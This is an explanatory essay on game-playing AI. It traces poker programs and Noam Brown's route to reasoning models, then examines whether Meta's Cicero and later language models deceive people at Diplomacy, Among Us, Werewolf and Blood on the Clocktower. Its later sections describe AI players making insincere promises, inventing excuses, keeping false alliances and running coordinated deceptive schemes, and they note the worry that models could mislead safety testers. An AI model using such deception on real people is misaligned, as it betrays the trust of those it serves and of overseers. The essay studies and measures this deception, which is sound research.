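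In a full run, the bettor's strategy changes too, so each strategy keeps adjusting to the other. In a two-player zero-sum game, their averages over all the rounds approach an equilibrium, and a player who follows it cannot lose in the long run if the players take turns going first. The early rounds of random play can distort these averages for a long time. Pluribus, the 2019 program that Brown and Sandholm describe, reduced this distortion early in its training by giving later rounds more weight. After 100 rounds, the first round counted for 1/5,050 of the total weight instead of 1/100.

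Even this method cannot cover every decision in no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have. Facebook AI (2019), Brown's employer when he worked on Pluribus, calculated that storing all the regrets would take more bytes than there are atoms in the universe. Programs therefore simplify the game by considering only a few bet sizes, since a $201 bet is much the same as a $200 one, and by treating similar hands as identical.

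### Planning during the hand

Libratus, Brown and Sandholm's program for two-player poker, started with a blueprint, a rough strategy produced by simplifying the game. It improved on the blueprint during play by solving subgames, the parts of a hand that remained to be played. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Libratus*, call this nested subgame solving.

When the hand reached a late stage, Libratus built a more detailed model of the remaining game, including the exact amount its opponent had bet. It then solved this model for every hand it might hold. Unlike a chess program, which can solve an endgame without considering the opening, a poker program must account for earlier bets because they affect which cards each player is likely to have. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus therefore had to find a solution that fitted the blueprint, rather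 than solving the subgame in isolation, so that an opponent could not profit by steering towards that part of the game. Libratus then played the action for the hand it actually held, and solved the rest of the game again after the next bet.

Libratus could plan this way only late in a hand, when it could calculate to the end. Six-player poker has too many possibilities for that, so Pluribus had to stop its search early and estimate the rest, which is what failed in rock, paper, scissors. It avoided that failure by letting each player in the search choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint and three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. If Pluribus considered an unbalanced strategy, an opponent in the search could switch to a continuation that punished it, just as switching to paper punishes a player who always picks rock.

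### The three matches

Carnegie Mellon University tested three poker programs against professionals between 2015 and 2019, the last with Facebook. Poker researchers measure results in multiples of the big blind, the compulsory bet that sets the stakes.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Result per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | Four professionals, one at a time | 80,000 | Lost 9.1 big blinds |
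| Libratus, 2017 | Four professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | Won 14.7 big blinds |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | Won 4.8 big blinds |

The figure for Claudico comes from Brown's lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026). Libratus finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, and beat each of its four opponents individually.

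The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than the evidence from Libratus's match. Its margin had a standard error of 2.5 big blinds, even after Brown and Sandholm used a statistical technique to remove much of the luck, so a 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to almost 10. They call the result significant on a one-sided test, with a p-value of 0.028. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and together lost 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. A third, Linus Loeliger, played after they had finished the paper and lost only 0.5, too little to distinguish from a draw. Facebook AI notes that many people consider Loeliger the best in the world at this form of poker. Together, the results make it likely that Pluribus was better than most of these players.

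Pluribus needed far less computation than its predecessor, Libratus. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) puts Libratus's preparation at around 15 million core hours (one core hour is one processor core running for an hour). Pluribus needed 12,400, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During play, Libratus used 1,400 cores and Pluribus used 28. Preparing for the harder version of the game therefore took less than a thousandth of the computation. Faster computers cannot explain this reduction, which came from better algorithms, whereas many of the gains in chess came from hardware.

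### How far the poker algorithms travelled

The poker researchers said from the start that their work had other uses. In 2017 Carnegie Mellon University quoted Tuomas Sandholm, Brown's doctoral supervisor, as saying that Libratus's techniques "are not specific to poker". Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* lists many possible applications, including electricity markets, political campaigns and medical treatment. Sandholm also had a commercial interest, having founded two companies that license the technology.

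The algorithms are general in the sense that they contain no advice from poker experts. Regret minimization will also approach an equilibrium in other two-player zero-sum games, given their rules. But somebody first has to describe the problem as a game, with a list of possible actions, the information each side has and a payoff for every outcome. This is much easier for an auction than for a political campaign. Facebook AI made a narrower claim than Sandholm, suggesting that the techniques might help with fraud prevention and cybersecurity. It acknowledged that they might fail when participants communicate or collude, since poker gives players little opportunity to do either.

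Brown pointed out another limit in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. His programs could consider every hand an opponent might have because two hidden cards allow only 1,326 combinations. Omaha, a form of poker with four hidden cards, allows 270,725. In the board game Stratego, each side hides the identities of 40 pieces, and there are far too many possible arrangements to list. Brown thought researchers could extend the poker methods to such games, but that this would bring them no closer to a language model that excels at programming. By then he had stopped working on poker and preferred to improve general reasoning, because he expected that a sufficiently good model would one day play these games well without special preparation.

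### What the poker competition discouraged

Brown believes the most valuable lesson from poker was about test-time compute, the computation a system uses while choosing a move or answering a question rather than during training. He also thinks the field's benchmark kept researchers from learning this sooner.

From 2006, research groups entered their programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Its first event was limit hold'em, a simpler game with fixed bet sizes. *Heads-up limit poker is solved* (2017) recalls that solving even this game had once seemed hopeless. Two researchers had written years earlier that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able" to solve full-scale poker. The competition gave the groups a shared goal, but it also limited computation. In a July 2024 thread reposted by the blogger caihuaiguang, Brown explained that the organizers saved money by allowing each program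 only two processor cores and a few seconds per hand, but did not limit training. He said teams spent more than $10,000 on training and neglected planning during play, which turned out to be essential for beating the best humans. Pluribus used 28 cores for about 20 seconds per hand, so it would not have qualified.

The poker competition limited computation in the way McCarthy wanted for chess, and according to Brown, those limits discouraged the most important idea. Brown has an interest in this account, since his own programs departed from the competition's approach, but the incentive he describes follows directly from the rules. He doesn't blame poker itself, and the same game led to different research once the opponents were professionals and programs had more time to compute.

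He has since raised the same objection to the way developers test language models. In his 2026 slides, he points out that safety tests usually give a model less than $100 worth of computation, although a government that wanted to misuse it could easily spend $10 million.

### From poker to o1

According to his speaker biography in *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown developed trading strategies and then studied algorithmic trading at the Federal Reserve before starting his doctorate. By early 2016, a year after Claudico's defeat, he thought he knew how to win the next match, and he worked on little else until it took place. His team couldn't afford to hire professionals for practice, so he had no reliable way to tell whether Libratus was good enough.

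Brown told Latent Space that in poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy, planning during play helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. He saw the same pattern in Go. AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move, and when it had to move instantly, it was noticeably weaker than the best human players. Language models at the time answered immediately, however hard the question was.

Brown made the argument before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, so the link from poker to o1 was not drawn only in hindsight. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, an interview from February 2023, when he still worked at Facebook's parent company, he said that researchers were scaling up training while the computation behind each answer stayed fixed. He added that the methods used in poker and Go had been specific to those games, and that a truly general way to use more computation when producing an answer could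 "unlock a lot of potential". He joined OpenAI later that year.

Hunter Lightman, a colleague on the o1 team, supports this account. He told Sequoia Capital that his early meetings with Brown were mostly about test-time compute, and that Brown would ask at various points, "Why don't we let the model think for longer?" Each time they tried it, the results improved. The model also began to detect its own mistakes and go back to try another approach, which the team had been wondering how to train it to do.

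### Would it have happened without poker?

Brown's account suggests that OpenAI would probably have built a reasoning model without him. In late 2021 he told Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that highly capable AI was a long way off because language models had no general way to reason. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought it might not be that hard to find. Brown later learned that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on the problem. He told Latent Space that the later work built on theirs and that he had been wrong about how long it would take.

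Lightman, by contrast, came to o1 after spending most of his time at OpenAI trying to improve language models at mathematics. He became convinced, without relying on a lesson from poker, when a model trained with the new method beat all the specialized mathematics systems his group had built, and when he read its working and saw it correct itself.

Researchers elsewhere had also found ways to get better answers from more computation. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that language models did better on some problems if a prompt encouraged them to write out intermediate steps. Google's Minerva model answered each mathematics problem many times and chose the most common answer, which raised its score on a standard test from 33.6% to 50.3%. Brown's slides cite both results and note that Minerva's gains levelled off before 100 attempts. Liu, in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a student's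 notes on the talk, suggests that repeated attempts often share the same mistake. Neither technique was as effective as training a model to reason at length, but both show that language researchers had reached the general idea without drawing on work on games.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a less useful comparison. Its R1-Zero model also learned to write longer and more accurate solutions through reinforcement learning, but it appeared after o1 had shown that the approach worked.

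The algorithms didn't carry over either. The o1 team has not published its full method, but its members describe a language model that learns by reinforcement to reason in words, which is very different from totalling regrets over hands of cards. Even the two games needed different forms of planning, since AlphaGo's tree search doesn't work in poker. Brown did take from poker a strong expectation that extra thinking time would improve results. Such an expectation can matter a great deal in a laboratory with limited computers, because it can affect which projects get them. Brown recalls disputes at OpenAI over how much to invest in reasoning, and a colleague who left for a competitor before o1's release, thinking that its developers had exaggerated its importance. Poker may therefore have helped reasoning models arrive sooner, though nobody can say by how much.

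Self-play, the other main reason for the success at Go and poker, has proved harder to transfer to other problems. In a two-player zero-sum game, a suitable self-play method leads towards a strategy that no opponent can beat. Brown illustrates the difficulty elsewhere with two models practising mathematics, where one is rewarded for setting problems that the other cannot solve. The first could ask for the product of two 30-digit numbers, which is difficult but teaches nothing useful. He had already met a similar problem in Diplomacy, where he began by looking for an unbeatable strategy, as he had in poker. He found that this worked badly in a game where players need allies and have to adapt to what others expect.

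## Diplomacy and the view that negotiation games build deceit

Unlike poker players, Diplomacy players need help from others to win. They get it by making promises, which the rules don't oblige anyone to keep. Critics of Cicero, the program that Meta built to play the full game with messages, argue that a system trained to win at negotiation may learn to deceive people even when the lab is trying to make it honest.

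### Why promises matter so much

In Diplomacy, Russia starts with four units and the other six powers start with three each, so a player who fights alone makes little progress. Players negotiate privately each turn before anyone reveals an order, so they have to act on promises they can't check.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the bargaining this produces. England tells Germany that a German fleet in Sweden could take St Petersburg from Russia, and offers to support the fleet's move into Sweden. Germany has to order the move before finding out whether England wrote the support order. England is also taking a risk, because Germany could agree and then attack the English fleet in Norway.

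A poker player whose bluff succeeds never has to show the cards, but in Diplomacy the orders become public at the end of the turn. The victim of a broken promise finds out at once, and the player who broke it may need the victim's help again a few turns later. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, who introduced Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (*Science*, December 2022), write that players must build trust "in an environment that encourages players to not trust anyone".

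### Why Meta moved from poker to Diplomacy

The Cicero team chose Diplomacy because, unlike earlier benchmark games, it depends on communication between players. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the big successes in chess, Go and poker all came in purely adversarial settings, where communication has no value. Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* repeats Brown's remark to Popular Science that Diplomacy was different because "it involves cooperation, it involves trust" and, most importantly, negotiation in ordinary language.

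For years, Diplomacy programs followed handwritten rules and played far worse than people, with or without messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some negotiated in a formal language for proposing alliances and moves. According to *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), the breakthrough was DipNet, a neural network that Paquette and colleagues trained in 2019 to imitate human games. DipNet played only the version without messages, as did later programs from other teams, which improved on imitation with reinforcement learning and regret matching, the technique from poker.

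The self-play algorithm that Brown and his colleagues first tried became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but it did badly with several human players because it had developed its own conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that self-play had worked for six-player poker because poker gives players few chances to cooperate. Language makes the problem worse, since programs that learn to talk only to each other tend to invent messages that no person can understand. Cicero therefore needed human data and had to stay close to human behaviour while it improved.

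### How Cicero decides what to do and what to say

Meta obtained records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of them included conversations, which contained almost 13 million messages. During a game, Cicero predicts what the others will do, plans its own move, writes messages that fit the plan and filters out the bad ones. It starts again from the prediction whenever it sends or receives a message.

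To predict another player, Cicero begins with a model that imitates people. Given the board and the conversation so far, this model assigns a probability $\tau(a)$ to each action $a$. But people sometimes promise one thing and do another, so Cicero adjusts the probabilities according to how much the player would gain from each action. If $Q(a)$ is the action's expected value to that player, the adjusted probability is

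$$p(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how closely the prediction follows the imitation model. Suppose Germany has promised Cicero its support, and the imitation model gives an 80% chance that Germany will provide it and a 20% chance that Germany will attack instead. Suppose also that attacking is worth 0.1 more to Germany. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the weight on attacking becomes 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 against 0.8 for keeping the promise, so the predicted chance of an attack doubles to 40%. If $\lambda$ is 1, it rises only to 22%. (These numbers are illustrative, and the program repeats the calculation many times because each player's best action depends on everyone else's.) Cicero has no separate lie detector for the messages it receives during play. It treats a promise as evidence of what a player will do and temptation as evidence against it.

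Cicero then chooses its own move. It picks the action with the highest value of

$$u(a) + 0.003\,\ln \tau(a)$$

where $u(a)$ is the action's expected value to Cicero, given its predictions, and $\tau(a)$ is now the probability that a person in Cicero's position would take that action after the same conversation. The second term favours moves that are consistent with what Cicero has said.

Bakhtin and colleagues call the planned move an intent, meaning a set of actions for Cicero and the player it is talking to. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes a message to match. If the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the message might ask Italy to support that move. To train the model to do this, Meta had to label millions of old messages with the moves they implied. The moves that players went on to make were unreliable labels because some players had been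 lying, so Meta trained a labelling model only on turns where a lie detector classified the players as truthful about their orders.

Diplomacy experts rated messages written in 126 game situations, before any filtering. The table compares Cicero's full language model with two simpler versions.

| Version of the language model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
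|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Filters then remove many of the remaining mistakes. A group of 16 classifiers screens for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter rejects messages that don't fit the intent, and a third estimates how each message would change the other players' behaviour and rejects those that would leave Cicero worse off. Without this last check, a program that wrote messages from its real plans would reveal its attacks to the players it was about to attack.

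### The league result and the attempt at honesty

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. An equal share among seven players would be about 14%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The website told users that the site had taken part in AI research, but nobody told these opponents that they were facing a program, and none of their messages during the games suggested that they had noticed.

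Several design choices were meant to make Cicero honest. It wrote messages about the move it actually planned to make that turn, and it learned from labels taken from turns that looked truthful. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that it had reached human level while being "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They had a practical reason to want honesty, since a partner who has been told Cicero's real plan can coordinate with it. On its project page, Meta presented honesty as one of Cicero's tactics.

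### The case against Cicero

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the published game records and reached the opposite conclusion in *AI Deception*. They define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, a program can deceive without having beliefs or intentions, as long as its behaviour would count as deceptive in a person and it is optimizing for something other than the truth, such as winning.

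Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France:

1. Cicero agreed with Germany on a plan to invade the North Sea, at England's expense.
2. It then told England that it would help if anyone moved into the North Sea.
3. Once England was convinced, Cicero reported to Germany that they could attack.

Park and colleagues argue that Cicero's promise to England was insincere from the start, because Cicero had already made its plan with Germany. Cicero finished that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

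In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When Russia's player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. Another time, Meta's servers failed for ten minutes, and a player asked where Cicero had been. It answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues point out that Meta wanted an honest player, took unusual trouble to build one and told the public it had succeeded. They conclude from these cases that if a team like that fails, others who care less about honesty are unlikely to do better. They also think deception is especially likely to emerge when developers train a system to win games with a social element, since misleading another player is often useful in such games. They warn that the same ability could help with fraud or election tampering, or let a system mislead the people testing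 its safety. They want regulators to classify AI systems capable of deception as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk".

Cicero's own formulas support part of this criticism. Suppose a person who had just made a promise would keep it 90% of the time and make a particular treacherous move 1% of the time. The term that favours consistency then adds 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.0135, to the value of keeping the promise relative to that move. If Cicero's values are shares of the final score, like its league results, it will break its word for a gain of little more than one percentage point. Bakhtin and colleagues also report using a smaller $\lambda$ for Cicero's own move than for its predictions of other players, to leave it room to depart from what a person would do, so it predicted that others would be more faithful to the conversation than it was.

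### Changing a plan and planning a lie

Meta's researchers had already answered this in December 2022, when they took questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official. They wrote that the best human players rarely lie, because lying destroys the trust they have built. They said Cicero didn't always do what it had discussed with another player, since its planned moves could change, but that "it does not intentionally lie".

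This is a reasonable description of the attack on Russia, if the agreement matched Cicero's plan when it was made. Cicero recalculated its plan after every message and played the most recent one when the turn ended. It wasn't designed to warn players to whom it had described an earlier plan. A person who regularly changed plans without warning others would soon be called unreliable, whatever their intentions, and Park and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on intentions either.

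It is a poor answer to the North Sea episode. But Park and colleagues probably go too far when they describe Cicero as planning to build a fake alliance. Its strategic planner accounted for conversation only in terms of the current turn's moves, and Bakhtin and colleagues list as a limitation that it did not model how messages affect relationships over a whole game. For later turns, the intents came from a model that imitates people. An assurance about what France would do if somebody attacked could easily fall outside the part of the system that Meta had tied to the real plan. Cicero had learned to write from human players, who often give their victims such assurances. England was misled either way, and this explanation is hardly reassuring about Meta's safeguards, but it makes the episode weaker evidence that Cicero had worked out a long deception itself.

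The message about a girlfriend also looks like imitation, because it had nothing to do with the board and people in online games often explain an absence that way.

Other researchers objected that Cicero was just playing the game. When *Patterns* published Park and colleagues' survey in May 2024, Michael Rovatsos, an AI professor at Edinburgh, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving* that backstabbing is as normal in Diplomacy as bluffing is in poker. Players know that they may be deceived. He added that they should know AI opponents may deceive them too. The league games did not meet this condition, because Cicero's opponents thought they were playing against people.

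Daniel Chavez Heras of King's College London accepted that Cicero's behaviour was deceptive but held Meta responsible. He argued that the program had done what its designers built it to do, and found it surprising that they "did not see or want to see" deceit as a possible outcome. He asked whether the program was more deceptive than a company that had tried to persuade the public it wouldn't lie to win.

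### Measuring the lies

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 new games to find out how often Cicero misled people and whether it did so more than a human player would, which a few striking episodes can't show. The researchers were from the University of Maryland, the University of Southern California, Princeton and Sydney, and had funding from DARPA. Each game had two to four human players, who knew that some of their opponents were programs, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. The games produced 27,665 messages.

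Before each round of talks, the human players entered the moves they planned to make, and the researchers took Cicero's planned moves from its internal record. A language parser extracted the moves that people and programs promised or suggested in their messages. If a player promised a move and didn't order it, the researchers counted a broken commitment. If a player adopted a move that someone else had suggested and that wasn't in their original plan, the researchers counted a successful persuasion.

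| From and to | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

By these measures, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as they broke theirs to each other, and it was also about half as persuasive. Yet the human players suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages from Cicero and in only 7.1% of those from other people. They caught just five of the 45 lies that other people admitted to telling them.

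People marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide the number of lies to Cicero and the number of lies to humans by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Dividing each number by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives about 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for humans, a relative difference that is still large but much smaller than in the published figures.

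The figures on broken commitments are the least reliable part of the study. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 51% of the messages the detector had flagged were broken commitments, and it had missed 29% of the real ones. The detector also looked back no further than the previous message and recognized only promises about particular moves. In one game, a human playing Italy assured Cicero, playing Turkey, of an alliance that the human didn't mean to honour, and the detector didn't flag it. It would probably have missed much of the North Sea episode for the same reason. Cicero may well break fewer specific promises than people do and still mislead them about whose side it is on.

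### Cicero won with its moves

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its copies held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. The final positions are better evidence of how well it played. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, and people finished with 1.0. For Turkey, the averages were 6.9 and 1.1. People did about as well as Cicero only when they played Italy.

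Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether sending messages improved Cicero's results. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which only three of the seven players could send messages. Some of these three used ordinary language, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best of these conditions added 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

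Jonathan May, one of the researchers, was blunter in an interview with USC. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) quotes him as saying of Cicero's messages, "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage." May thought Cicero played well because it had studied a great many games and knew which moves to make. The test without messages can't fully establish this, because every player in it was a copy of Cicero, which is harder to persuade than a person. A silent Cicero might do worse against people who expect an answer. But the test and the low rate of persuasion in the human games together make it unlikely that Cicero owed most of its victories to its messages.

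These numbers offer little support for critics who think Cicero won by being a master manipulator. But Meta had picked Diplomacy because winning was supposed to require negotiation, and Cicero won mainly through tactics. A machine can win a game without an ability that human players need. This had already happened in chess, where the founders expected that a winning program would have to reason like a person, and programmers found that it could search instead.

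### Language models at the same board

By 2025, language models could play full-press Diplomacy without special training. Every, an online publication, entered 18 of them in a project called AI Diplomacy and broadcast the games. Its newsletter, *Would your llm ever lie to you*, describes dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours each. DeepSeek's R1 opened one with the threat "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners. The makers' Product Hunt announcement, *AI Diplomacy*, says that Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone", even when it was losing.

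The makers also wrote that seeing whether the models could lie and betray was "the cherry on top", so they had reason to pick out the most dramatic games. Still, the contrast between o3 and Claude is useful because both had the same rules, map and goal. If the game alone produced deceit, they should have behaved more alike. What their developers had done beforehand seems to have mattered a great deal.

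*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more systematic version, with a test harness that lets any language model play. The harness is a program that turns the board into text, passes messages between the players and collects their orders. It can also replay a critical moment many times to show how a model's choices vary. Larger models played best, but smaller ones could still finish a game.

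The 2025 preprint of *Democratizing Diplomacy* reports that models broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player's unit or to join an attack, and kept more of their promises to defend or stay neutral. They betrayed their immediate neighbours more than other players. These rates are not directly comparable with Cicero's 0.8%. The preprint's rates are shares of promises, while Wongkamjan and colleagues calculated Cicero's as a share of all messages, most of which contained no promise about a move.

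Not every broken promise involves deceit. To keep a promise of support, a model has to order the right unit to support the right move into the right province, while to keep a promise of neutrality it only has to leave another player alone. A careless model would therefore break support promises most often, which is the pattern in the results. Telling carelessness from deceit would require evidence of what the model was planning when it made the promise, like the evidence Wongkamjan and colleagues collected from their players.

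The preprint presents the well-timed betrayals as evidence of strategic reasoning that emerges without explicit training. Nobody trained the models on this harness, but they may have learned from examples of deception elsewhere. Anthony Cohn, a professor at Leeds who commented on Park and colleagues' survey for the Science Media Centre, was not surprised that language models deceive, because they learn from huge amounts of internet text and from plays and books whose plots often depend on deception. The opponents in the tests were also mainly two small models, Mistral-Small and Devstral-Small, and a trick that works on them might fail against a stronger player.

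### Does the game reward lying or only permit it?

The rules of Diplomacy give no points for lying and take none away. A player scores by holding supply centres, so any penalty for a broken promise has to come from the other players. Suppose that breaking a promise gains $G$ centres now, and that an ally's future help is worth $V$ centres. Let $p$ be the chance of getting that help after keeping the promise and $q$ the chance after breaking it. Betrayal then pays when

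$$G > (p - q)V$$

If the help is worth 4 centres and betrayal cuts the chance of getting it from 80% to 30%, breaking the promise loses 2 centres on average, so a player shouldn't do it to gain 1. On the last turn $V$ is zero, so any gain justifies betrayal. The same is true of a betrayal that wins the game outright. Diplomacy therefore tends to reward a player who keeps promises for most of the game and breaks them at the right moment. This is roughly what Meta's researchers said about the best human players and what Every saw in o3.

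How much a lie hurts the liar also depends on who is playing. Cicero's league hid the players' usernames, so a reputation for treachery couldn't easily follow anyone into the next game. If an opponent forgets or forgives, $q$ is almost as large as $p$, and honesty brings very little benefit. People in the 24-game study lied more to Cicero than to each other, and Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest they did so because they believed it didn't hold grudges.

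Cicero had only a weak version of this penalty. Its value function, which estimated how good a position was, ignored conversations, so it rated a position reached by betraying an ally as highly as the same position reached honestly. A human player would expect the betrayed ally to be less helpful for the next ten turns. Some of Cicero's treachery may therefore have been bad strategy, encouraged less by Diplomacy than by the simplified version of the game that Meta used to train it.

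Because of that training, Cicero's play is also inconclusive about whether practising negotiation teaches a system to lie. Cicero learned its moves partly through self-play, but Meta left conversation out of those games because simulating it would have taken too much computation. It learned to write by imitating people. During play, a filter rejected messages that would hurt its position, but Cicero was never rewarded for a message in training. Every and Duffy and colleagues tested language models without training them on Diplomacy. The critics predict that a system will learn to lie if it negotiates in words and is then adjusted to do more of whatever won. Neither Cicero nor the language models of 2025 learned to play Diplomacy that way.

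## Werewolf and the view that deception games are needed as tests

Cicero and some 2025 language models misled other players at Diplomacy without any reward for doing so. Researchers who use Werewolf and similar games as tests start from this evidence. They argue that models can already deceive, so declining to measure the ability doesn't remove it, and that a game is a safe place to measure it. Deception is also much harder to avoid in Werewolf than in Diplomacy, because a Diplomacy player can try to win honestly, but a werewolf who admits to being one will usually lose.

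### Why look for lies in a game

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) presents a text version of the video game of the same name for language models to play. Five crewmates try to finish their tasks and vote out two impostors, who try to kill crewmates without getting caught. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found it surprisingly hard to get models to deceive naturally. They argue that most earlier tests either studied statements the model hadn't produced itself or gave the model a persona and pressured it to lie.

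In their game, the prompt gives only the rules and the objective, with no examples of deceptive play. A model playing the impostor has to work out for itself that it should mislead the others, and how. One impostor, played by Meta's Llama 3.3, killed a crewmate and then planned to call an emergency meeting itself, reasoning in its private notes that this would turn attention to other players.

The program that runs a game of Among Us or Werewolf also records every player's role and who killed whom, so researchers can compare what players claim with what happened. When a chatbot gives a customer false information, an observer can't easily tell whether it lied or made a mistake.

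Google DeepMind gave a wider set of reasons in February 2026, when it added Werewolf and poker to Kaggle Game Arena, the platform it had opened with chess. Kelly wrote in the announcement that real decisions, unlike those in chess, seldom rest on complete information. DeepMind added poker to test how models handle risk. It added Werewolf to test "soft skills" and to support safety research, because models that play both sides have to detect manipulation as well as attempt it.

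These two purposes for Werewolf can conflict. A company choosing an office assistant would want the model with the highest score, but a safety researcher would find that score worrying if the model had earned it by playing as a werewolf. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) leans towards the first purpose. It names Google Cloud, which sells AI services to businesses, as a partner and stresses the teamwork that companies will need from their AI agents.

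### How to score a liar

The simplest measure is how often a model wins in each role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso turn this into two Elo ratings, Deception Elo for a model's games as an impostor and Detection Elo for its games as a crewmate. They calculate both much as chess federations do, but they use the crewmates' average rating as the rating of an impostor's opponent.

Deception Elo counts only wins, and an impostor can win without saying anything deceptive. The impostors win if they kill enough crewmates or if the game reaches its limit of 50 steps. The crewmates can win without identifying anyone, by finishing their tasks. Talk may matter more than these rules suggest. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports that O'Gara's *Hoodwinked* (2023), a test based on a similar game, found that stronger models deceived better mainly because they argued more persuasively, not because they acted differently.

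Teams make win rates harder to interpret. In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that a player can make poor decisions and still win because of strong teammates. A werewolf can also survive by echoing the villagers and adding nothing. In one game they describe, the Witch, a villager who can save the werewolves' victim, had saved another player during the night. A werewolf then claimed to have been the victim, and the Witch believed it. The Witch should have known at once that this was false, so the lie's success is better evidence of the Witch's poor play than of the werewolf's skill at deception.

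Song and colleagues therefore stopped scoring models by wins. They took decisive moments from more than 80 televised games between people and asked models to pick from a list what the best player on the winning side had done. About half of the models scored below 50%. This method also has a weakness, because it treats one player's choice as the only right answer.

Researchers can also label individual statements, but a player's role doesn't settle whether a statement is a lie. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 5,404 statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf, warns that a werewolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken. In *WOLF*, speakers privately report whether each of their statements was deceptive, and the other players judge it too.

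*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a separate language model to check each Among Us statement twice against what the player knew. The researchers keep only the statements on which the two verdicts agree. Crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers had to create all 1,616 crewmate falsehoods, a quarter of the collection, by instructing models to make specific false claims.

*Telling FIBS* also leaves out statements that mislead without asserting anything false, and these may be the most common kind of deception. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Meta's Llama 3.2 in every role. The impostors mostly equivocated, making vague or hedged statements they could later deny, and rarely lied outright, so a simple count of false statements would have missed most of their deception. They became more deceptive under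 social pressure, but this rarely helped them win. The study used only one fairly weak model from 2024, so stronger models may behave differently.

### A conspiracy in Clocktower

The best recent evidence of what strong models can do comes from Clocktower Bench, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. He spent about $20,000 building the test and having models play Blood on the Clocktower. The rankings are based on 386 games in which copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team. A weak model therefore can't win because of stronger teammates, although copies of one model may understand each other better than a mixed team would.

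Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was the year's first flagship model. GPT-6 Astra, released seven months later, was about 430 Elo points better, so it would win about 92% of games against Opus 4.6. Patel attributes the improvement to better strategic reasoning and coordination, and to more consistent play over a long game.

One game shows what this involves. GPT-6 Astra played the evil team, whose leader is called the Demon, against a good team of Claude Opus 5.5 players. The scheme had four steps:

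1. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who receives a clue about who is evil.
2. One of the Demon's helpers had a power that didn't depend on staying alive. It told the Demon privately that it was "expendable" and suggested that the Demon accuse it.
3. The Demon made the accusation, and the good players executed the helper.
4. The Undertaker, a good character who learns the role of an executed player, announced that the helper had indeed been evil.

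The good players concluded that the Demon was the Investigator and trusted it more than anyone else in the game, and it killed them one by one until the evil team won. Its accusation against the helper was true, so a test that labelled each statement separately would have labelled the accusation honest, even though it was the most damaging move in the game.

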